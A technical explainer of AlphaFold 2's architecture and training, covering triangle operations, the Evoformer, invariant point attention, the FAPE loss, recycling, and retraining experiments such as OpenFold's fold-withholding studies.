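Jumper and colleagues found in 2021 that networks with only one kind of triangle operation, multiplication or attention, were still highly accurate, though using both worked better. More recent work suggests that some designs can do without triangle attention. In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) removed all triangle attention from Boltz-1, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, along with the updates to the per-residue features in the main stack. On 533 test structures,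 the simplified model matched the original's average lDDT of 0.78 after about a third less training time. Boltz-1 processes its alignment in a short separate module, so the result may not carry over to the Evoformer, which keeps the alignment in all 48 blocks.

They also trained a version that kept attention along the sequence but dropped the pair updates from the main stack. The simplified model had a higher lDDT than this version on 93.7% of the test complexes. For complexes of an antibody and its target, the version without pair updates made acceptable predictions in 8% of cases, compared with 23% for both models that had them.

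Another of their experiments suggests that only a few of the products in triangle multiplication matter much. Deleting entries of the pair representation at random before the products quickly damaged predictions once more than a quarter were gone, but deleting the 75% of entries with the smallest magnitude made hardly any difference. Restricting $k$ to residues within 256 positions of $i$ and $j$ in the sequence made predictions substantially worse, so the products that matter include some between distant parts of the chain.

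### Consistency that the network can violate

The triangle operations make it easy for the network to learn consistent distances, but nothing in the Evoformer enforces the triangle inequality. A linear layer converts the final pair representation into a probability for each of a series of distance ranges, and training penalizes the network for giving the true range a low probability. Distances in a real structure always satisfy the inequality, so accurate predictions will mostly satisfy it too. The network can still predict impossible distances, such as 5, 6 and 14 Å for the sides of one triangle.

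A set of distances can also satisfy the triangle inequality without describing a possible structure. If five points were all 5 Å from one another, every triangle among them would satisfy the inequality, but at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions. The structure module, the part of AlphaFold 2 that produces coordinates, removes any remaining contradictions, because the distances between points placed in space are always consistent with one another.

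Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, measured how consistent the pair representation is at each of the 48 blocks of OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They used 552 proteins that OpenFold predicts well. At each block they trained probes, which are small separate models that use the network's internal numbers to estimate the distance between two α-carbons in OpenFold's final structure. For every set of three residues, they then calculated how much the longest estimated side exceeded the sum of the other two. For the triangle with sides of 5, 6 and 14 Å, the excess is 3 Å.

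The violations rose to a peak around blocks 6 to 10, fell until about block 20, rose to another peak around blocks 30 to 34 and then declined for good. They did not shrink from block to block, so the triangle operations do not steadily enforce consistency.

As a control, Khire and colleagues shuffled each protein's errors among pairs at similar distances. The shuffled errors produced many more violations at every block, so the network's errors fit together better than random errors of the same size. However, the shuffled violations rose and fell in a similar way, so part of the pattern may only reflect the size of the errors. The experiment shows that consistency rises and falls inside the network, but it can't establish that the triangle operations cause the improvements.

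### Closing the loop, 48 times

Within each Evoformer block, the MSA and pair representations exchange information in only two ways. The outer product mean carries information from the MSA representation to the pair representation, and the pair bias in row attention carries it back, which Jumper and colleagues describe as closing the loop. Earlier networks used an outer product once, but the Evoformer uses one in every block, so improvements in either representation can improve the other.

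In the toy alignment, the loop might run as follows. The first block's outer product mean records in $z_{ij}$ that columns $i$ and $j$ tend to hold opposite charges. The triangle operations strengthen or weaken this entry according to the pairs around it. In the second block, the bias $b_{ij}$ raises the attention between $i$ and $j$ in every sequence, including those where the two residues show no sign of a connection. The features of residue $i$ then include more information from residue $j$, which gives the next outer product mean better input.

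In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that the bias comes to track contacts in OpenFold, Boltz-1 and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a protein language model. In the middle and late blocks of all three, the bias by itself clearly separated pairs of residues within 8 Å of each other from pairs further apart, so attention along the sequence in those blocks is partly attention between residues that are close in space.

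It is less obvious why the loop should run 48 times, since two blocks are enough to connect distant residues. One triangle update combines two sides, so it can connect $i$ and $j$ through one intermediate residue. A second can connect them by a route with four steps. Two blocks contain eight of these updates, after which the routes can have 256 steps, more than enough to pass through every residue of myoglobin.

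Gradual refinement is the better explanation, and Jumper and colleagues looked for it in the trained network. They kept the Evoformer fixed and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks, to show what structure the network would produce if it stopped there. AlphaFold 2 normally runs the whole stack four times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, so this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. The structures improved smoothly after the first few blocks.

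The number of blocks needed varied widely between proteins. For LmrP, a 408-residue protein with two domains, AlphaFold got both domains right within the first few blocks, and the later blocks mostly adjusted how the domains pack together. For ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein of only 106 residues, AlphaFold rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the blocks. The intermediate structures are not the path a real protein follows as it folds. For one 863-residue target, they included long unphysical strings.

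Later experiments found that the blocks specialize. Khire and colleagues skipped one type of operation in OpenFold from the first block onwards, extending the skipped stretch one block at a time. When they skipped the pair transition, the TM-score of the final prediction fell by about 0.7 as the stretch grew from 10 to 20 blocks. When they skipped the triangle operations, the sharp drop came only when the stretch reached about block 30. When they skipped the MSA transition from the last block backwards, most of the damage came as the stretch extended through the middle of the stack. These tests are cumulative, so they show when the network can no longer compensate but don't isolate any one block's contribution. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) also suggests that the 48 blocks are not equivalent, but it follows a single protein.

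### What the block costs

The triangle operations require a lot of computation because they process every residue $k$ for every pair $(i, j)$, which gives $L^3$ combinations for a protein of length $L$. Doubling the length multiplies this work by eight. The memory for the pair representation grows as $L^2$, so it increases fourfold.

The alignment operations grow more slowly with length, but they also depend on the number of rows. The table gives the number of attention scores per head, or products of two vectors, that each step needs for an alignment with 512 rows.

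| Step | Grows as | 153 residues | 1,300 residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row attention | $S L^2$ | 12 million | 865 million |
| Column attention | $S^2 L$ | 40 million | 341 million |
| Outer product mean | $S L^2$ | 12 million | 865 million |
| Each triangle operation | $L^3$ | 3.6 million | 2.2 billion |

These counts give only a rough comparison, because a score or product takes more computation in some steps than in others. The alignment steps need more scores and products than the triangle steps for a protein the size of myoglobin, but the triangle steps need more for a chain longer than 512 residues. Hayduk estimates that a single triangle multiplicative update on 256 residues takes about 2 billion multiplications and additions. The stack performs 96 of these updates in each pass.

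In practice, the running time grows less steeply than $L^3$ because some parts of the network scale less steeply. On one V100, a graphics processor from 2017, Jumper and colleagues' network took 1.1 minutes for 384 residues and 2.1 hours for 2,500. The longer protein has 6.5 times as many residues and took about 115 times as long, compared with 42 times for quadratic growth and 276 times for cubic growth. The processor's 16 GB of memory ran out at around 1,300 residues, when the pair representation alone has about 216 million entries.

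Several groups have since tried to avoid the cubic scaling. Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, replace the sum over $k$ with a convolution along the sequence, so computation grows as $L^2 \log L$. In training, the new operation ran on average 2.8 times as fast as an optimized version of triangle attention. But it combines $z_{ik}$ with $z_{ki}$ and never uses $z_{jk}$. In place of the side between $j$ and $k$, it uses only their separation in the chain, so it can't apply the triangle inequality as triangle attention can.

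### What the pair representation contains

In the supplement to the AlphaFold 2 paper, Jumper and colleagues plotted attention weights from the pair representation and from the alignment. Such plots show where the network gathers information, but a high attention weight does not prove that the final structure depends on that information.

Khire and colleagues used linear probes to estimate final distances from $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ at each block. The share of variation in those distances that the probes recovered ($R^2$) rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 by about block 18, hardly changed until block 33, and then climbed to 0.93. They also built rough three-dimensional models from the estimated distances. Compared with OpenFold's final structure, these models had an average TM-score above 0.5 by block 9 and above 0.7 by block 18. A score above 0.5 usually means that two structures have the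 same fold.

The overall fold is therefore largely present after a fifth of the stack, at least for proteins that OpenFold predicts well. All 552 proteins had a final TM-score above 0.7 against experiment, and the probes measured agreement with OpenFold's own prediction. The results don't show what happens inside the network when a prediction goes wrong, which is the more interesting case for unfamiliar proteins. Khire and colleagues also turned recycling off, so the 48 blocks ran only once.

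A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Lu and colleagues tested whether editing the arrays changed the predicted structure. In one experiment, they took the network's internal features for a β-hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a turn) in one protein and copied them into a helical region of another. When they did this for both arrays in all 48 blocks, the network predicted a hairpin there in about 40% of some 10,000 attempts.

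They then edited one block at a time in the successful cases. In OpenFold and ESMFold, replacing the sequence features worked best in the early blocks, and replacing the pair features worked in later ones. Blocking the sequence-to-pair channel in the early blocks kept the pair representation from moving towards the hairpin at all. This is consistent with the network first writing information about the residues into the pair representation and later working out the geometry there.

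Some of the early information is chemical. Lu and colleagues found the direction in feature space that separates positively from negatively charged residues. They shifted the features of two neighbouring helices toward opposite charges along this direction, without changing the amino acids. All three networks then predicted hairpins, as if the two segments attracted each other. In ESMFold, shifting both strands of an existing hairpin toward the same charge moved them apart by about 10 Å on average. A similar edit along a direction for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, exposed the previously buried side of helices in all three networks.

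In the late blocks, the pair representation mainly encodes the distance between residues. A linear probe recovered this distance with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 in each network, and the probe's weights gave a direction along which the estimated distance shrinks. Moving the pair features of two segments along this direction drew the segments together and often created a hairpin. Multiplying the entire pair representation by a constant before the structure module expanded or contracted the whole protein. These edits are much stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that the structure module relies on the distances the probes find.

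Some of the edits produced broken chains or overlapping atoms, and a predicted hairpin does not mean that the real sequence would form one. The response to charge shows that the networks have learned a regularity that resembles physics, but not whether they learned it as a general rule or from the many hairpins in the PDB whose facing strands carry opposite charges.

The pair representation may hold more than distances and chemistry. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on complexes of proteins with small molecules. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses internal numbers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched annotations in UniProt, the main catalogue of protein sequences and their functions. The features could also predict Boltz-2's estimate of how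 tightly a molecule binds, which is not a measured affinity.

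## From the pair representation to atomic coordinates

After the last Evoformer block, the pair representation contains a good estimate of most distances between residues, which must still be converted into atomic coordinates. AlphaFold 1 converted its distances with a separate optimization procedure. AlphaFold 2 uses a small neural network, the structure module, which DeepMind trained together with the Evoformer, so training also adjusts the Evoformer to reduce errors in the final coordinates.

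The structure module takes in the pair representation, which it does not change, and the single representation, which has one vector of features per residue. The single representation comes from the first row of the MSA representation, the row for the query protein. The structure module does not use the rows for the homologs, so any useful information in them must already be in the pair or single representation.

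### Each residue as a rigid body

The module describes the backbone of each residue $i$ by a frame $T_i = (R_i, t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the position of the α-carbon and the rotation $R_i$ gives the residue's orientation. The frame's x-axis points from the α-carbon towards the carbon that bonds to the next residue, and the backbone nitrogen lies in the xy-plane. A point with coordinates $x$ in this frame has the position $T_i \circ x = R_i x + t_i$ in space, and $T_i^{-1}$ converts a position in space back into the frame's coordinates.

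Jumper and colleagues call this description a "residue gas", because nothing holds neighbouring residues together. The bond between two residues can stretch or break, and often does during the calculation. Describing the chain by its backbone rotation angles would keep it intact, but changing one angle would move every residue after it. A 5° change moves a residue 50 Å from the axis of rotation by about 4.4 Å, so correcting one loop would require compensating changes elsewhere. With free frames, the network can move the loop without moving the rest of the protein.

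Every residue's frame starts at the origin with the same orientation. In each of eight rounds, an attention layer updates the single representation using the current positions, a small network processes each residue's features separately, and a linear layer moves the frames. The eight rounds share one set of weights, whereas each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks has its own. The module therefore has to learn a single procedure that improves a structure at any stage, from the initial frames to a nearly finished protein.

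### Invariant point attention

The attention layer is called invariant point attention (IPA). Each residue computes ordinary queries and keys from its features, along with a few query points $\vec q_i^{\,p}$ and key points $\vec k_j^{\,p}$, which are positions in its own frame. For one attention head, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left[w_L\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{c}} + b_{ij} - \frac{\gamma\, w_C}{2}\sum_p \left\lVert T_i\circ\vec q_i^{\,p} - T_j\circ\vec k_j^{\,p}\right\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

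The dot product compares the features of the two residues, as in ordinary attention. The bias $b_{ij}$ comes from the pair representation. The sum lowers the score as the distance grows between the query points of residue $i$ and the key points of residue $j$, after the frames place both sets of points in the same space. The network learns the strength of this penalty, $\gamma$, for each head, while $w_L$ and $w_C$ are constants that keep the parts of the score on a similar scale.

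Suppose a head has one query point and one key point per residue, and the penalty is 0.02 per square ångström. Points 5 Å apart lower the score by 0.5, which multiplies the weight by 0.61 before normalization. Points 20 Å apart lower it by 8, which multiplies the weight by about 0.0003.

The distance term can only lower a score, so a pair of residues keeps a high weight only if its points nearly coincide or its other terms are large. AlQuraishi (2021), who peer-reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper, argues in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that this favours nearby residues. AlQuraishi also speculates that the layer might learn to detect specific arrangements, such as the exact placement of three residues that some enzymes need for their reactions. One residue could place its query points where the other two should be, so that it would attend strongly to them only if they were there.

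With the weights in hand, residue $i$ collects a weighted sum of the other residues' values, a weighted sum of the pair features $z_{ij}$, and a set of averaged points:

$$\vec o_i^{\,p} = T_i^{-1}\circ\sum_j a_{ij}\left(T_j\circ\vec v_j^{\,p}\right)$$

The value points $\vec v_j^{\,p}$ start in the frame of residue $j$. The formula averages them in global coordinates and converts the result to the frame of residue $i$. A linear layer then combines all the attention outputs into an update of the single representation. The pair representation therefore affects both the attention weights and the content of the update, and Jumper and colleagues describe this as the main way it controls the structure.

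### Why rotating the protein changes nothing

A protein has no preferred direction in space, so a prediction should not depend on which way the protein happens to face. Suppose that we rotate the whole structure by $Q$ and shift it by $u$. Every point $y$ moves to $Qy + u$. For a query point $y_i$ and a key point $y_j$, both already placed in space, the squared distance becomes

$$\lVert (Qy_i+u)-(Qy_j+u)\rVert^2 = (y_i-y_j)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(y_i-y_j) = \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2$$

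The shift cancels, and $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix for any rotation, so the distance between two points does not change. For example, the points (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) are 5 Å apart. A quarter turn about the z-axis takes them to (0, 3, 0) and (−4, 0, 0), which are still 5 Å apart. The dot product and the bias do not involve positions, so every attention weight stays the same.

The averaged points also keep the same coordinates in the frame of residue $i$. Because the weights add up to 1, rotating and shifting all the points moves their average by the same rotation and shift. The frame of residue $i$ moves in the same way, so the average's coordinates in that frame don't change. Liu, Elaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Invariant Point Attention*, checked this numerically by applying random rotations and shifts to clouds of points, and found that the output of an IPA layer changed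 by less than 10⁻⁶.

A linear layer converts each residue's features into six numbers that update its frame. Three of them, $(b, c, d)$, define a rotation through the quaternion $(1, b, c, d)$, scaled to length 1, and the other three define a shift. If all six are zero, the frame does not move. If $(b, c, d)$ is (0, 0, 0.1), the residue turns by about 11° around its own z-axis. The module applies each update in the residue's own frame, $T_i \leftarrow T_i \circ (R, t)$, so if the whole protein were rotated, every update would rotate with it and the final structure would differ only in orientation.

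Later work suggests that a network does not need this property built in. AlQuraishi was surprised that removing IPA hardly reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy as long as the network was still rerun on its own output, a process called recycling. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) reports that ordinary transformers can learn to use distances when they receive plain coordinates. AlphaFold 3 replaced the whole structure module with a diffusion module that does not guarantee this property. Other networks still use IPA, including the one in *Sequence-Informed Geometric Evaluation of RNA 3D Structures* (2026).

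IPA's main practical drawback is that its memory use grows with the square of the protein's length. Liu and colleagues' measurements imply about 2.4 GB for 1,000 residues. They reduced this to about 75 MB by expanding each squared distance, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2x\cdot y$, so that the whole score becomes a single dot product. Existing software can process this without storing the full table of weights. Their method also requires the pair representation to be a product of two much smaller arrays, which the Evoformer's output generally is not.

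### Side chains and the final relaxation

The frames place only three backbone atoms per residue. Bond lengths and the angles between bonds hardly vary from one protein to another, so the module takes these from standard tables and predicts only the rotations about bonds to place the other atoms. The angle ψ places the backbone oxygen, and the angles χ₁ to χ₄ place the side chain. The number of χ angles depends on the amino acid, from none in alanine to four in lysine.

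This leaves the network with far less to predict. Tryptophan, the largest amino acid, has 14 atoms besides hydrogen, which have 42 coordinates in total. The module needs only six numbers for the residue's frame and three angles (ψ, χ₁ and χ₂). It outputs each angle as a sine and a cosine, because 179° and −179° are very different numbers for almost the same rotation.

This construction does not keep neighbouring residues properly bonded or prevent atoms from overlapping. An extra penalty in the last stage of training discouraged such violations but did not rule them out. A separate program therefore relaxes the network's output, adjusting the atoms step by step to lower their energy in Amber, a standard set of equations for the forces between atoms. This restores the bonds and removes clashes.

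Jumper and colleagues found that relaxation did not improve accuracy as measured by GDT or by lDDT on α-carbons. Neither score penalizes clashes, so removing them does not in itself raise the score. The result also fits with how relaxation works, since it moves atoms to a nearby arrangement with lower energy. If the network has predicted the wrong fold, relaxation will normally tidy the structure without correcting the fold.

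### Frame-aligned point error

During training, the network needs a measure of how wrong its coordinates are. Comparing raw coordinates would penalize a perfect structure that happened to face another way. AlphaFold 2's main measure, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), instead compares where each atom lies relative to each residue. With asterisks for the experimental structure, it is

$$\text{FAPE} = \frac{1}{10\text{ Å}}\;\underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\;\min\left(10\text{ Å},\;\left\lVert T_i^{-1}\circ x_j - T_i^{*-1}\circ x_j^{*}\right\rVert\right)$$

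Here $x_j$ is the position of atom $j$, and the mean runs over all combinations of a frame and an atom.

Suppose that in the experimental structure, residue $i$ sits at the origin with its axes along the coordinate axes, and an atom lies at (6, 0, 2). The prediction has the same arrangement, but rotated a quarter turn about the z-axis and then shifted 10 Å along the x-axis. This puts residue $i$ at (10, 0, 0) and the atom at (10, 6, 2), 7.2 Å from its experimental position. In the frame of residue $i$, however, the predicted atom is still at (6, 0, 2), so the error is zero.

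If the network had put the atom at (10, 6, 5), its position in the frame would be (6, 0, 5). The 3 Å error would contribute 0.3. An atom 25 Å from its correct place counts as only 10 Å off and contributes 1. The average contribution of these three cases is (0 + 0.3 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.43.

FAPE is sensitive to orientation. If a residue's frame is rotated 10° from its correct orientation, an atom 20 Å away can appear up to 3.5 Å out of place, even if both residues' α-carbons are in exactly the right positions. This trains the network to point each residue's side chain the right way. FAPE also penalizes a misjudged hinge less than r.m.s.d. does. If a protein has two equal domains that are each predicted perfectly but wrongly placed relative to each other, only the comparisons between domains are wrong. These are half of all comparisons, so FAPE cannot exceed 0.5.

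The 10 Å limit keeps a few very large errors from dominating the loss, but the network gets no signal about which way to move an atom whose error exceeds the limit. According to Hayduk, the developers therefore removed the limit from the backbone version of the loss in 10% of training batches. The backbone version applies after each of the eight rounds, so the network is trained to produce a reasonable structure even in the early rounds. A version that covers all atoms, including the side chains, applies only at the end.

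### Left hands and right hands

A protein structure and its mirror image have the same internal distances, so the distances predicted from the pair representation don't determine which of the two the network should build. Mirroring turns every right-handed α-helix into a left-handed one, which real proteins almost never contain.

FAPE distinguishes a structure from its mirror image. Reflecting the whole structure through the xy-plane of residue $i$'s frame leaves the frame unchanged, because the three atoms that define it lie in that plane. An atom at (6, 0, 2) in this frame moves to (6, 0, −2). It is still 6.3 Å from the α-carbon, so its error would be zero under a loss based on distances. Its error under FAPE is 4 Å, which contributes 0.4. The network can't avoid this by choosing other frames, because a frame can only rotate and shift, and no combination of rotations and shifts produces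 a mirror image.

Jumper and colleagues call FAPE the main source of handedness in AlphaFold. A loss that compares only distances cannot distinguish a protein from its mirror image. *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (Dilip, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ESM3, a later language model that handles protein structures as well as sequences, was trained on differences between distances. ESM3's developers added a separate loss on backbone directions, which Dilip and colleagues think was mainly meant to rule out mirror images.

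FAPE does little during training to correct large rigid pieces that face the wrong way. *FAFE* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the relative orientation of two nearly rigid chains is off by an angle θ, the rotational part of FAPE behaves like sin(θ/2). Its slope, which drives the correction, is proportional to cos(θ/2), so at 170° it is about 9% of its value near zero. Wu and colleagues found orientation errors above 90° in most of AlphaFold 2's predictions for complexes of an antibody and its target. After they retrained the network with a loss that depends on the angle itself, it docked 52% of their test complexes acceptably, nearly three times AlphaFold 2's rate.

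### Recycling

Once the structure module has finished, AlphaFold 2 runs the whole network again, and the new pass starts from the results of the last one. Three results go back in: the first row of the MSA representation, the pair representation, and the distances between the predicted β-carbons (the first atom of each side chain, or the α-carbon in glycine, which has no side chain). The network sorts the distances into 15 ranges and adds everything to its usual starting values:

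$$m_{1i} \leftarrow m_{1i} + \text{Norm}\left(m_{1i}^{\text{prev}}\right), \qquad z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \text{Norm}\left(z_{ij}^{\text{prev}}\right) + \text{Linear}\left(\text{range}\left(d_{ij}^{\text{prev}}\right)\right)$$

"Norm" is a normalization layer. On the first pass there are no previous results, so the network uses zeros. The network feeds back distances rather than coordinates, so the orientation of the first structure has no effect on the next.

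Recycling greatly changes the pair representation's starting values. On the first pass, without templates, each pair's values reflect only its two amino acids and their separation in the chain. On the second pass, they also include what the first pass computed for that pair. The Evoformer can then reprocess the alignment using a complete predicted structure, for instance by giving less weight to a correlation between two residues that the structure places far apart. For a protein with no homologs, the later passes add computation but no new evolutionary evidence.

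By default, AlphaFold runs three recycles after the first pass, for a total of four passes through the same weights. Training used a random number of passes and computed weight updates from only the last one, so the network learned to improve drafts of varying quality without the memory needed to train through all four passes.

### Watching the structure form

In the trajectory experiment described earlier, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module on each of the 48 blocks, so four passes produced 192 intermediate structures. The predicted structure of LmrP settled within the first few blocks, while that of the much shorter ORF8 took nearly the full depth of the network. In a 2,180-residue polymerase from a virus that infects bacteria, some domains formed quickly and others took much longer.

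These trajectories may make the early blocks look better than they are. Each extra structure module was trained on the features of its own block, so it could learn to fill in structure that those features lacked. Later evidence still supports the general picture for easy proteins, because Khire and colleagues also found the fold early in OpenFold, using probes much simpler than a structure module.

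AlQuraishi proposed an explanation for the difference between LmrP and ORF8. With a deep alignment, the network may derive the structure almost directly from coevolution, as older methods did. With a shallow one, such as ORF8's, the later blocks and the structure module would have to do more of the folding, perhaps using general patterns in how proteins pack. As support, AlQuraishi cites an experiment by Jumper and colleagues in which removing both IPA and recycling substantially reduced AlphaFold's accuracy for shallow alignments.

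That result shows that repeated refinement matters more when there are few homologs, but not what the network has learned that lets it refine. It could be applying something like physics, or fitting the sequence to folds it learned from the PDB. The trajectories can't distinguish these possibilities because Jumper and colleagues published only four, for proteins that differ in length and number of domains as well as in alignment depth.

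## Training data, and retraining with folds left out

Researchers can test how far AlphaFold 2 depends on the folds in its training data by retraining it with some of them left out. If it still predicts a withheld fold correctly, it can't have memorized that fold, though it may be reusing parts of others.

### The experimental structures

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on protein chains that the PDB had released by 30 April 2018. Researchers have solved the structures of some proteins hundreds of times, with different mutations or bound molecules, and others only once. The team therefore grouped the chains at 40% sequence identity and picked each chain with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a group of 500 chains was sampled as often as a group of one.

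This balances groups of similar sequences but not folds. A superfold with hundreds of families that share less than 40% sequence identity still makes up hundreds of groups, so the network trains far more on common folds than on rare ones.

In the main stage of training, each example was a random stretch, or crop, of 256 residues. This stage used about 10 million examples and took a week. Fine-tuning took four more days and used larger alignments and crops of 384 residues. Cropping greatly reduces the computation in the triangle operations, but a 256-residue crop contains only about 6.6% of the residue pairs in a 1,000-residue protein.

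A network trained this way can predict proteins of more than 2,000 residues, which is surprising because the same stretch of sequence can fold differently in different proteins. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi gives two reasons why this works. Coevolution between two columns does not depend on how far apart they are in the chain, and the network receives the whole chain as input when it makes a prediction.

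### Self-distillation

DeepMind also trained on proteins without solved structures. It first trained a network on the PDB alone, then used that network to predict structures for 355,993 diverse sequences from Uniclust30, using their full alignments. Finally, it trained the same architecture again from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the confident predictions and 25% from the PDB.

Training on the first network's predictions could still improve the second network, because the second had a harder task. It received cropped proteins and random subsets of their alignments, but its targets were the structures that the first network had derived from the full alignments. This trained it to reach the same answer from fewer sequences, which should help with proteins that have few homologs. However, the first network's confident mistakes also become training targets for the second.

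Self-distillation also makes it harder to tell which folds were new to AlphaFold 2. If the first network confidently predicted a fold that was not in the PDB by April 2018, the final network may have trained on that prediction, though not on an experimental structure of the fold.

Later work suggests some caution about training on predicted structures. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, trained several networks to choose an amino-acid sequence for a given backbone. The networks recovered 34–44% of the natural residues after training on experimental structures, but 17–28% after training on AlphaFold's predictions of similar proteins. The two sets of structures differed by about 0.2 Å on average, but the predicted ones were more regular. Choosing a sequence depends on much finer structural detail than predicting a fold does, so the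 result does not directly test self-distillation.

### Losses for distances and hidden residues

FAPE, the main loss, compares the final coordinates with the known structure. Two other losses act directly on the Evoformer's output. One trains the pair representation to predict distances between residues, and the other trains the MSA representation to restore hidden residues.

For the distance loss, the network assigns probabilities to 64 ranges of distance between the β-carbons of each pair of residues. According to Hayduk, the ranges divide the span from 2 to 22 Å equally, so each is about 0.31 Å wide, and the last one also covers all larger distances. If $b_{ij}$ is the range that contains the true distance, the loss is

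$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\;\ln p_{ij}(b_{ij})$$

A network that gave all 64 ranges equal probability would have a loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16. If it split the probability equally among four ranges, including the correct one, its loss would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct range, so probability placed in a neighbouring range helps no more than probability placed 10 Å away. Training rewards the network for making distances easy to read from the pair representation, so it is not surprising that Khire and colleagues' simple probes could recover them.

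For the other loss, the network assigns probabilities to the 23 possible symbols at each hidden or altered position in the alignment, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. If the network used only the composition of column *i* in the toy alignment, its best prediction for a hidden residue there would give the correct one a probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it also used column *j*, which always holds the opposite charge, it could predict the residue with certainty and reduce the loss to zero. This reduction of 0.69 equals the mutual information between the columns, which is 1 bit when calculated with base-2 logarithms.

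The masked loss can also favour direct correlations over indirect ones. In the earlier example, A and C are correlated only because both touch B. Given the residue at B, the residue at C adds no information about A, so the best predictor of A uses the real contact with B and ignores the false one with C. The trained network may not reach this ideal, but the loss pushes it towards it without needing solved structures. Jumper and colleagues nevertheless trained the network on both tasks together, using the same proteins, instead of training it on alignments first.

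Other losses train the side-chain angles and the confidence score.

### Removing one part at a time

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with components removed to measure what each part contributes, and compared them with the average of three complete networks. They tested the networks on the 87 domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 later PDB chains for which older structures provided little template coverage. Templates with at least 30% sequence identity covered no more than 30% of the residues in each of these chains.

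The PDB alone was enough to train an accurate network, and self-distillation improved it considerably. Some other components mattered mainly for hard targets. AlQuraishi notes that removing the masked loss substantially reduced accuracy for shallow alignments. The masked loss gave no benefit when the alignment held only the query, which makes sense because a single sequence has no columns to compare. Templates made little difference on average, but they mattered when the alignment was shallow or missing.

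Jumper and colleagues also tested the finished network on the CASP14 proteins with fewer sequence databases. Mean GDT fell by 0.4 points without BFD, 0.7 without MGnify, and 6.1 without both, so each database could largely make up for the loss of the other.

These averages hide large differences between proteins. Most scores barely changed, but a few rose or fell by more than 20 points. An average drop of about 6 points could come from one protein in seven losing 40 points while the rest lost nothing. The proteins at risk had few relatives in the standard catalogues, so sequences from soil and seawater could determine whether their predictions succeeded.

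### Retraining on fewer structures

DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not the code for training it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training code and data in *OpenFold*. They trained the full version on about 132,000 distinct PDB chains and about 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

OpenFold closely matched AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports a mean GDT-TS of 73.8 on 90 domains from CASP15 in 2022, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. OpenFold was trained on experimental structures up to December 2021, more than three years past AlphaFold 2's cut-off, but this gave it no visible advantage.

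A full training run took about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but the network reached about 90% of its final accuracy within the first 1,500 hours. Ahdritz and colleagues could therefore retrain it many times, stopping each run early, usually after about 7,000 training steps. They left out self-distillation, which trains the network on predicted structures, from these runs because the predictions came from a network that had trained on the whole PDB and could have carried information about the withheld proteins.

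The first retraining experiments used random subsets of the protein chains in the training data. The test set was nearly 200 recent proteins from CAMEO, an online service that continuously assesses structure predictions. Accuracy was measured by the lDDT of the α-carbons, which runs from 0 to 1. With the full data, a short run peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With only 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the data, the network passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64.

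For comparison, the first AlphaFold had a median lDDT of 0.62 at CASP13 in 2018. The two tests used different proteins, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of AlphaFold 2's advantage comes from its design rather than from more training structures.

### Withholding whole folds

A random subset of 1,000 chains still contains examples of many folds. To test the model on unfamiliar folds, Ahdritz and colleagues removed entire CATH categories from the training set. They used about 440,000 classified domains, covering 1,385 topologies and 42 architectures, and trained without templates so that the model could not see a withheld fold that way.

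For the topology experiment, they chose 100 topologies at random, removed every chain containing any of them from the training data, and tested the network on one chain from each. They then trained further networks on smaller and smaller shares of the remaining topologies. The architecture experiment worked the same way, with 100 test chains from five withheld architectures.

The networks kept some accuracy even after the most severe cuts to the training data. A network trained on 5% of the topologies, about 64 folds and 2,000 chains, had an lDDT of nearly 0.6 on the topologies withheld from training. A network trained on a single architecture peaked at about the same level.

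Because each experiment had its own test proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues also tested every network on the CAMEO set:

| Share of remaining categories used in training | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topologies | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.678 | 0.567 |
| Architectures | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.586 |

Removing half of the topologies from the training data lowered the score by only 0.02, but removing 90% of them lowered it by 0.13. The variety of folds matters as well as the number of chains. Training on the 2,000 chains from 5% of the topologies gave a score of 0.567, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen chains gave 0.64 on the same CAMEO proteins.

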